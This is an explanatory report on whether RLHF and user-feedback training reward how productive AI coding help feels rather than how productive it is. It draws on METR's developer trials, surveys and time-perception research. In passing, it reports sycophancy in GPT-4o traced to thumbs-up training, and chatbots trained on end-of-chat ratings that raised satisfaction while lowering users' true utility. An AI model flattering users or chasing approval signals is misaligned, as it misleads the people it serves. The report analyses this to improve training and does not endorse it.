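# Human feedback that rewards felt productivity rather than realized productivity

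## Felt productivity, realized productivity and training from human feedback

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on users' reactions, such as ratings, choices between two answers, replies and edits. Those reactions depend on how useful the help seemed, which may differ from how useful it was. Programming is a good place to study the difference because the work leaves behind timestamps, tests and bug reports.

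Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug in a program that reads dates. Within a minute the assistant returns a patch and a tidy explanation. The developer reads both, changes two lines, runs the program once, feels fast and clicks the thumbs-up button. The company logs the click and later uses it to train the next version of the assistant. Nobody knows how long the fix would have taken by hand, since the developer fixed the bug only once, or whether the patch will yet break something.

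Felt productivity is how much faster or more productive a user believes AI help has made them. Realized productivity is the change the help actually made, measured against the same work without it or with a different model. The perception–outcome gap is felt minus realized productivity, for the same people on the same measure. If a developer thinks the assistant cut the time for a week's work by 30%, but the actual reduction was 10%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

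The condition that both gains use the same measure is easy to break. In a survey from May, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people how AI had changed the value of their work, and they reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times. METR distinguishes value from speed. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon when it would otherwise have taken far longer, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. METR expects speed gains to overstate value gains, and suspects that many people think of speed even when asked about value. Subtracting a measured speed gain from a reported value gain therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

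### How a preference becomes a trained model

Preference training adjusts a model to produce responses that people rate more highly or choose more often. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) breaks RLHF into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers first train the model to follow instructions, usually on example questions with good answers. They then collect preferences by having the model write two responses to the same request and asking a person to pick the better one. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, this step covered about 33,000 requests. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give a response. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for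 each request and response.

A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects those scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here A and B are two responses to the same request, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that people choose A is about 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it is about 95%. Fitting means changing the reward model's parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave it, so the penalty is about 0.1 for a choice predicted at 90% and about 2.3 for one predicted at 10%.

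The score is not measured in minutes saved, bugs avoided or any other unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the score stands for whatever the people making the comparisons reacted to, and that the data leave it poorly determined for responses unlike those they compared. The reward model is therefore a proxy, an easily measured quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters.

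In the last step the model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol x is a request and y a response. π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a request, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score over requests and π's responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's responses of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the response to π₀'s. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily divergence is penalized. A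 larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to raise the score.

The penalty exists because the starting model already has abilities worth keeping and because the reward is only a proxy. It limits how far any mistake in the scores can move the model, but it doesn't help detect the mistake.

### Clicks, replies and tests

In the standard recipe, paid annotators following guidelines make the choices, not users like the developer with the bug in the date program. But companies also train on users' clicks. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that an April update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered its users, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week, attributes this partly to too much focus on short-term feedback.

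In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a message. They combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and penalised drift from the starting model much as in the formula above. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The paper shows that user clicks can be used in training, but it provides little evidence about code.

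For code, the better-documented source of feedback is the developer's next message. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team took conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. "No, revert it" counts as rejection, while accepting the result and moving straight to a new requirement can count as approval. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the labels were negative and only 3.5% positive. Training on these labels improved the model on all five coding benchmarks tested, so developers' reactions clearly contain useful information. The team also calls user judgments "grounded in actual utility". That may be right for a patch that crashes at once, but it is less obvious for one that looks fine, because the developer replies before finding out whether it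 keeps working.

Human feedback is also only one of several training signals. Lambert treats preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as separate stages of modern training. In the second, a program checks whether a mathematics answer matches the correct one or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they cost little to run, give the same score every time and are unaffected by flattery. It concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check. The Qwen Team also combines signals, using tests for bug fixes, scoring rubrics for web pages, user replies for everyday agent work, and an AI evaluator for building whole projects.

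If training includes the tests, a patch that pleases the developer but fails them will lose out. The tests don't measure how much code the patch adds, how easy it is to maintain, how confident the explanation sounds, or whether the assistant asks a question before it starts. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, and an error in felt productivity would probably have most of its effect there.

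### A chain of five claims

For felt productivity to distort training, the first four of these claims have to hold. The fifth concerns the remedy.

1. Users misjudge the help. Their felt productivity departs from their realized productivity in a consistent direction, beyond ordinary scatter.
2. The misjudgment differs between responses. One answer to a request earns more undeserved credit than another answer to the same request.
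3. Feedback signals carry the misjudgment. The mistaken impression shows up in what people click, choose, accept or write back.
4. Optimization amplifies it. A model trained on those signals produces more of whatever earns undeserved credit, and realized productivity suffers.
5. Later outcomes can correct it. Feedback that people give after seeing the consequences, or that developers compute from the consequences, trains a better model.

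Some of the evidence on amplification and correction comes from outside programming. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that advise simulated customers on what to buy. When they trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose while the customers' true utility fell. When the evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating, both rose. These results may not apply to code, because a developer can run a program before rating it, whereas the simulated customers could not try out a television before rating the chatbot.

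The first claim does not by itself establish the second, because productivity studies mostly compare working with AI to working without it, while preference training compares one AI response with another. Suppose developers overrate every response to a request by the same amount, c. The formula for preferences contains only the difference r(B) − r(A), so c cancels, and people choose as they would have with perfect judgment. Lambert likewise notes that adding a constant to all the scores changes no predicted preference. The optimization step is also unaffected, because the expected reward goes up by c whatever the model does, so the same model still comes out best. This remains true if c varies between kinds of request, as long as it is the same for all responses to a given request.

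Suppose response A saves a developer ten minutes and response B saves twenty. If the developer overestimates both savings by 25 minutes, A seems to save 35 minutes and B 45, and the developer correctly prefers B. Now suppose A comes with a confident explanation that leads the developer to overestimate its savings by 25 minutes, while B is terse and the developer overestimates its savings by only five. A then seems to save 35 minutes and B 25, so the developer prefers the worse response. The average overestimate is 25 minutes in the first case and 15 in the second, so a study that compared work with and without AI would flag the first case, even though only the second leads to the wrong choice.

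Developers whose estimates are right on average might still overrate long answers and underrate short ones, and the average would hide it. So the size of the gap between felt and realized productivity is weak evidence about training, though it is some evidence of how well people can judge AI's help. Someone who cannot tell whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on a task may not do much better at ranking two similar patches. Random errors in those rankings largely average out over many thousands of comparisons, but errors that consistently favor or penalize one kind of response do not.

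Single ratings, such as a thumbs up, contain little information about which responses were better if everyone feels helped all the time, because nearly every response gets a thumbs up. A uniform overestimate can therefore weaken the signal without biasing it.

### What a randomized trial adds to a survey

A survey can measure felt productivity but not realized productivity, because respondents did each piece of work only once, with AI or without. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't doesn't solve this, because the two groups may differ in skill, and the AI users may give the assistant the tasks that suit it.

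*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that compared how much time developers thought AI saved them with its measured effect. Developers listed real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks alike on average, so a difference in working time beyond what chance would produce must come from the permission to use AI. Developers could still decline to use AI when it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it. Afterward, they believed AI had shortened their work by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

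Listing the tasks before the flip also matters. If the researchers had instead counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase submitted for review), AI could have raised the count just by making code wordier or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Randomization does not prevent bias when developers choose which tasks to submit or whether to take part. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR (2026) concluded in February that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been in early 2025, but that the new data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

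Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and randomizing which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design is also closer to preference training because it compares two AI models, though over a working day rather than a single response. To test the second claim in the chain, researchers would also need each participant's rating of the help, so they could check whether the model people rated higher was the one that got them further.

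## Developers' estimates set against measured time

METR ran the trial by Becker and colleagues between February and June 2025, with tools that are now several generations old, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The trial still matters because the developers also estimated how much time AI had saved them, and hardly any other study of real work has collected both estimates and measurements.

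### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks

On average, the 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years and contributed 1,500 changes. The projects were open source and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed bug fixes, new features and other jobs that needed doing anyway, and broke large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. Before the coin flip, they forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.

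Developers completed 136 tasks with access to AI and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour and gave most of them a subscription to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers mostly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models at or near the frontier at the time. For every task, they recorded their active working time until the code was ready to merge, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. These times were also self-reported, but developers could clock them as they worked.

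To estimate the effect of access to AI, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

ln T = α + β · A + δ · ln F + ε

T is the time a task took, and ln is the natural logarithm. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Fitting the model gives α, β and δ, and exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change in time due to AI access. Because the model uses logarithms, an increase from 20 minutes to 24 counts the same as an increase from five hours to six.

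The equation uses the forecast as a measure of difficulty. Developers made it before the coin flip, so the flip can't have influenced it. Including it mattered because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that, without AI, those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106. Dividing the AI group's average time by the other group's gives a slowdown of 34%. The equation gives 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

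Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed about 119. The perception–outcome gap is 39 percentage points. If the true slowdown were 2%, the bottom of the interval, the gap would still be 22 points, although this ignores the uncertainty in the developers' own estimates.

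The 20% comes from a single exit-survey question about how AI had changed the time needed for the issues in the experiment. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 1 meant no change and 0.5 meant half as fast, so a 20% cut in time corresponds to 1.25. Becker and colleagues averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers were summing up weeks of work from memory. Nobody asked them to rate individual AI responses or to estimate the time saved on each task after finishing it. The trial therefore measures an overall impression, which differs from the thumbs-up a developer gives a patch a minute after receiving it.

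Experts who had not worked on the tasks made a larger error in the same direction. Before the results were known, 34 economics experts predicted on average that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. They had detailed information about the projects and the study design, and METR paid them more for more accurate predictions. Their error can't have come from using the tools in the trial. Developers may likewise have formed most of their final estimate before the trial, since after weeks of work it differed from their forecast by only four points.

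### What the developers judged well

The same developers had a good idea of which tasks would take long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI access and 0.59 for tasks without, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. This is compatible with their large error about AI because a correlation doesn't change when every forecast is too low by the same proportion. Someone who expects 80 minutes for a task that takes 119, and underestimates other tasks by the same proportion, still correctly expects it to take about twice as long as a task that takes 60.

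Becker and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much time the developer had expected AI to save. They found no slowdown on tasks with an expected saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. The groups are small, and they treat such breakdowns as suggestive. Still, developers seem to have had some sense of where AI would help more, even though they misjudged how much it would help overall.

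That distinction is central to preference training, because an error shared by all responses cancels out when people choose between them. The result suggests that people who badly misjudge the average effect of AI can still make some finer judgments. It doesn't show that developers can rank two AI responses, since they were comparing different tasks in advance.

### Objections to the trial

The sample of sixteen developers is small. Accounting for similarities between tasks by the same developer barely changed the interval, though resampling whole developers widened it somewhat. Because the interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, the finding that AI slowed these developers at all is less secure than the finding that it didn't save them anything like 20%. In Becker and colleagues' separate estimates for each developer, three quarters were slower with AI.

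Another common objection is that the developers didn't know the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. The trial provided basic training, and developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as those without. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks per developer didn't remove the slowdown either. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which critics could take as a sign that skill takes longer to build. After publication, a second developer reported having misstated their experience, which was over 100 hours. Including that person's tasks brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle whether long practice helps.

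Becker and colleagues checked the developers' self-reported times against the length of their screen recordings. They found a slowdown of 25% from the recordings and 24% from the self-reported times for the same tasks. Hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry, but it applied to both groups of tasks. The researchers avoided a bonus per task because it might have led developers to split tasks up or lower their standards.

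Developers may also have done more work on each task when they used AI. A task such as "improve the error messages" can be done more or less thoroughly, and if AI makes extra work easier, the added time may produce a better result. Developers wrote 47% more code on AI tasks relative to the forecast size of the task, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16), and more code does not necessarily mean more functionality. Developers who said their tasks had grown when they used AI were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown. The evidence is weak in both directions, and Becker and colleagues list the growth of tasks among ten factors whose effect is unclear.

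The experiment may also have encouraged developers to overuse AI, as several said it sometimes did. The estimated slowdown was greater among those who said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible, but the researchers see no clear effect in the limited data.

Missing tasks are a smaller problem here than in the later study. A few developers left assigned tasks unfinished, but the slowdown was still 21% among those who had finished everything. About 12% of tasks had no completed review by the end, so the researchers filled in a value for the time spent on changes after review. Even when they assumed an extra hour for every such task in one group and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

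Becker and colleagues agree with their critics that these developers were unusual because they were experts working in their own large, mature codebases, where an assistant has the least to add and much of the important knowledge isn't written down. The developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had mostly found gains, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The size of the slowdown can't be applied to other programmers, and there is no good reason to apply the 39-point gap to them either.

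The developers' misjudgment may itself have caused part of the slowdown, since anyone who noticed that AI made them slower could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore count overoptimism among five likely contributors. If they are right, felt productivity affected how developers worked as well as what they said afterward.

### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out longer pieces of work on their own. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial and 47 new. As METR (2026) reported in February, the estimates had moved toward a speedup:

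| Trial and group | Change in time with AI access | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports a speedup of "-18%" for returning developers. The minus sign, which is easy to misread as a slowdown, means that the tasks took less time. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speedup by itself.

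METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part and others held back tasks. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then cuts the total from 16 hours to 12, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI helps with from the trial, the remaining five take ten hours by hand and nine with AI. The measured saving would then be 10%, even with perfect randomization.

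Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks in that group. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. METR considers these problems less severe than the missing people and tasks, but together they are why it describes its central estimate as a poor guide to the real effect.

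Using developers' reluctance as evidence of a large speedup is somewhat circular, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. The argument still has some support, since developers in that trial did have some sense of which tasks suited AI. If that was still true, the withheld tasks probably had larger savings than the submitted ones, and the estimates are too low by an unknown amount.

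The follow-up also doesn't show whether the gap between perceived and measured speedup closed. Some developers claimed very large speedups, but METR published no average estimate from the participants to compare with the measured times. If the returning developers still believed in late 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time, their belief would have almost exactly matched the central estimate. That would be poor evidence that their judgment had improved, because the measured effect would have changed while their belief stayed the same.

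### Surveys in 2026

Since then, evidence about felt productivity has come mostly from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while respondents estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

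Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. The late-2025 trial found 18% less for one group and 4% less for the other. The difference between the survey and trial figures is not a new measure of the perception–outcome gap, because the survey covered different people doing different kinds of work with newer tools, and the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. In a footnote, METR says the early-2025 trial is the only study it knows of that collected both a survey estimate and a field result for the same people on the same measure.

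The survey gives some reasons to doubt the largest claims. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The answers also depended on wording, as two of the questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably not typical of those who didn't.

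METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the first trial, which may have made the answers more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or do work in which AI adds less value. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which would be hopeful because it would mean that people can learn to discount the feeling of speed. The survey didn't measure outcomes, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

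Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them have varied widely in surveys by Atlassian, which sells software for development teams, including AI coding tools. In its 2024 survey, only 38% said that AI saved them any time, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. A year later, Atlassian (2025) surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and the share of developers reporting savings had risen to 99%. In the full report, *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68% said they saved more than ten hours a week.

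In 2026 the share of developers who reported that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell to about a quarter. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss news report on the survey of more than 1,100 developers and about 400 managers, gives 25%, while InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) gives 26%. Yet 87% of developers agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster. Both results can be true if the time saved on writing code goes into other work, and 65% did report extra effort reviewing AI-generated code. Inside IT also reports that 72% experienced more friction than before AI. That figure may be too high, because InfoQ reports that 28% experienced noticeably less friction, and the remaining 72% presumably include people who noticed no change.

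Actual savings are unlikely to have collapsed in a year when the tools improved so much. The change in sample between the two surveys and extra time spent reviewing may each explain part of the fall in reported savings. Developers may also have become better at noticing the reviewing time, or have got used to AI and forgotten how long the work took before. Whatever the causes, at least one year's answers were probably far from the actual savings.

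The two surveys also disagree about the direction of change. METR also asked its respondents to think back, and the median respondent put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Atlassian's respondents reported shrinking time savings over roughly the same period. The results aren't directly comparable, because METR asked people to recall changes in value, while Atlassian repeated a survey about hours saved. Still, someone using users' impressions to track the progress of AI tools would have reached opposite conclusions from these two sources.

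### An experiment in which programmers guessed too low

The best counterexample to the early-2025 trial is an older experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript, some with and some without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. The Copilot group finished in 56% less time, but participants estimated the gain at only about 35%.

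The developers underestimated how much time they saved, on either reading of their 35% estimate. If they meant that they took 35% less time, the estimate was 21 percentage points too low. If they meant that they got 35% more done per hour, which is equivalent to taking 26% less time, it was 30 points too low.

Becker and colleagues point out that the task was unrepresentative of most software work and probably resembled much of the model's training code. Programmers could also see the automatic tests that their server had to pass. The 56% is therefore a poor estimate of how much Copilot helped with ordinary work in 2023. But the programmers still underestimated how much it helped them on this task, so people can also fail to notice the full benefit of a tool.

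Across the two experiments, the measured effect of AI ranged from 19% more time to 56% less, a spread of 75 points, but participants' estimates of the time saved were 20% and about 35%, only 15 points apart. This suggests that people may expect a moderate boost from AI and adjust that expectation too little after using it, rather than having a constant bias in its favor. They would then overestimate AI where it does badly and underestimate it where it does very well, which would explain the errors in both directions without assuming that either group was unusual. Two experiments with different people, tools and tasks can't establish this, and the explanation doesn't fit the threefold speed gain in METR's survey unless the shared expectation has risen a great deal since the experiments.

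### How general is the gap?

A wider search of the literature points toward overestimation, though less firmly than it first appears to. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. It collected 167 results from the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, and sorted them by direction and by whether they rested on developers' perceptions or on objective measures such as time and bug counts.

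| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Mixed | Negative | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 71.1% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 90 |
| Objective | 54.5% | 29.9% | 1.3% | 14.3% | 77 |

The 17-point difference in positive results is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because it treats several results from the same paper as independent. The difference also isn't a perception–outcome gap in the sense used here, because the two rows don't describe the same people on the same measure. For example, the top row may include a satisfaction survey at one company and the bottom row a count of bugs at another.

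Survey wording and coding rules also favor perceived gains over measured ones. Many surveys ask how strongly people agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool." Someone who disagrees may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse, and the reviewers note that such questions can hide negative effects. The reviewers themselves counted a result based on a statistical test as positive only if it was significant, but counted a result based on survey shares as positive if favorable answers were clearly the most common. A small experiment that found a real but imprecise time saving would count as neutral, while a survey in which 60% felt faster would count as positive.

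Researchers also seem to examine unfavorable results more closely. Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that researchers had discussed as possible influences on their productivity results, such as experience or task complexity. Of these, 21 came from a single paper, the METR trial, which found a slowdown. The median paper discussed one. Some of the favorable results, both perceived and objective, might look weaker if examined as closely.

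On this evidence, developers probably overestimate AI's help more often than they underestimate it, especially when they are experts working in code they know well. But the evidence doesn't support a general correction, such as subtracting 39 points from whatever people report. The only direct field measurement comes from 16 developers using tools from early 2025, and developers in the laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues underestimated the help. Nobody has published both felt and realized productivity for the same developers doing their own work with current agents, so even the direction of today's gap is an inference from older tools and surveys.

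## Why AI help can feel faster than it is

To say how much time an assistant saved, a developer has to subtract one duration from another:

time saved = time without AI − time with AI

To judge how much time AI saved, a developer has to compare a remembered time with an imagined one, and can get both wrong. Suppose a bug fix took 15 minutes with an assistant and would have taken 18 by hand. A developer who remembers spending 10 minutes and imagines that the fix would have taken 25 by hand will report saving 15 minutes, when the real saving was three.

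Experience does little to correct such errors, because tasks vary so much. Domenic Denicola, who maintains a browser engine written in JavaScript, completed 19 tasks in the METR trial and described them on domenic.me. One task with AI took over four hours instead of the 30 minutes he expected. Without AI, one task took six minutes instead of 20, and another took 90 instead of 60. With estimates off by that much in both directions, nobody could detect a 19% slowdown from their own 19 tasks.

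People also misremember how long they worked. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, compared students' estimates of their time on programming assignments with estimates derived from keystroke logs. Across 105 submissions by 33 students, the median student estimate was 1.45 times the logged time. The log-based method treats most long pauses as breaks, so it may miss some thinking time, but the error is still large.

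By itself, that error would make AI look worse, since the time spent with it would seem longer. But if people also overestimate how long the work would have taken without AI, by the same proportion, they overstate the hours saved while getting the percentage right. For example, if a task takes ten hours by hand and eight with AI, overestimating both by 45% gives 14.5 and 11.6 hours, so a saving of two hours becomes 2.9. Surveys that ask for hours saved per week can therefore overstate the saving even when the percentage would be right.

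### Which of the two times people get wrong

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured both predicted and actual times for 24 short tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One sample of 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and a sample of 1,001 did them, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o.

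| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long the tasks would take without AI, but underestimated how long they would take with it. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted the whole task would take with AI. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working without it.

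These were forecasts rather than memories, and no task took more than about five minutes. The time spent typing a prompt matters much less in two hours of programming. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues also differed in that they had recorded their working time on every task, and those records show the slowdown. Either they answered the exit survey without consulting the records, or they imagined that the AI tasks would have taken much longer without AI, but the trial doesn't show which.

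### Where the developers' time went

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, then analyzed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. They spent a larger share prompting AI, waiting for and reviewing its output, and doing nothing visible on screen.

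Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the AI's work and wrote the code by hand.

This suggests that AI help may feel fast because a complete-looking draft appears within a minute, while the reviewing, debugging and cleanup come later. The recordings and surveys document that later work, but the idea that developers give it too little weight is a conjecture. The developers had already done nearly all of it when they estimated their overall speedup, so they would have had to forget or discount it. In contrast, a user who clicks thumbs-up on a fresh patch hasn't done that work yet, and some of it may not emerge until another person reviews the code. In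 the trial, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and nine when it wasn't, though that difference could be due to chance.

Developers might also not count the time they spend waiting for the AI. One reported browsing Twitter while it worked, though another never waited more than about 20 seconds. On the recorded AI tasks, developers spent about 4% of their working time waiting and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, these activities would take about 15 minutes. A developer who forgot all of that time would still remember 104 minutes, but the developers' estimates imply 80. Uncounted waiting and reviewing can explain only part of the gap. The rest would have to come from forgetting other time, such as time spent prompting, or from overestimating how long the work takes by hand.

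Developers are sometimes right to leave out waiting time when they estimate the benefit of AI help. Denicola suggests running many agents in parallel and reviewing one agent's code while the others work. A developer who does this loses little time to waiting, so counting every agent's full running time would understate the benefit.

### Effort and time

People may also assume a task was quick because it felt easy. This can explain the gap only if AI reduces effort more than it reduces time, and people mistake the saved effort for saved time.

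Some evidence suggests that AI reduces effort. In the tasks set by Yu and colleagues, average mental effort was 2.36 on a seven-point scale without AI and 1.74 with it, although the tasks took nearly the same time. But when other participants could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. In the METR trial, one developer said that AI tasks "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues list "trading speed for ease" among the possible causes of the slowdown that they could neither confirm nor rule out.

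The evidence that people confuse effort with time is weaker. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues overestimated how much effort the tasks would take without AI but predicted the time accurately. If they had been judging time by effort, their time estimates should have been too high as well.

Laboratory studies of time perception don't clearly support the idea either. In *The effect of attention and working memory on the estimation of elapsed time*, participants judged intervals of 30 to 90 seconds while doing a memory task. They underestimated the time more when the task was harder, which suggests that easier work should feel longer. A 2010 meta-analysis had found the opposite pattern when people learn only afterward that they must judge the time, but *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* failed to replicate it. The intervals in the first study were also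 much shorter than an afternoon of programming.

Research on teaching offers a closer parallel, though it concerns learning rather than time. Deslauriers and colleagues found in 2019 that undergraduates learned more in active classes, where they worked on problems instead of listening to a lecture, but felt they had learned less. In a larger survey, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Students may have read the extra effort as a sign of poor progress. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because more advanced students judge their own learning better.

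People can tell enjoying a task from doing it faster, at least in hindsight. Denicola had more fun getting an agent to write repetitive tests than writing them by hand, but added, "But I don't think it was faster." Denicola's essay appeared after the trial's results, so it doesn't show what Denicola would have said without knowing them.

### Polished answers

A fluent, confident answer may make the work seem closer to finished than it is. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that people who feel confident, or feel that a matter is settled, ask fewer questions and check less. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

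Fernandes and colleagues came closer to a test by having people answer reasoning questions from the US law school admission exam with ChatGPT's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes their two studies, with 246 and 452 participants. AI raised scores by about three points, but users overestimated their scores by about four points. The researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-ratings, so carelessness is less likely to explain the error. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that most users prompted ChatGPT only once per question and often accepted the answer unchecked. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident.

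These experiments document the overconfidence well but don't establish its cause. Fernandes and colleagues didn't compare polished answers with clumsy ones, so users may have trusted ChatGPT because of its reputation rather than its prose. They also asked users about correct answers, not about time. Overrating an answer makes someone overestimate the time saved only if its mistakes have to be fixed later.

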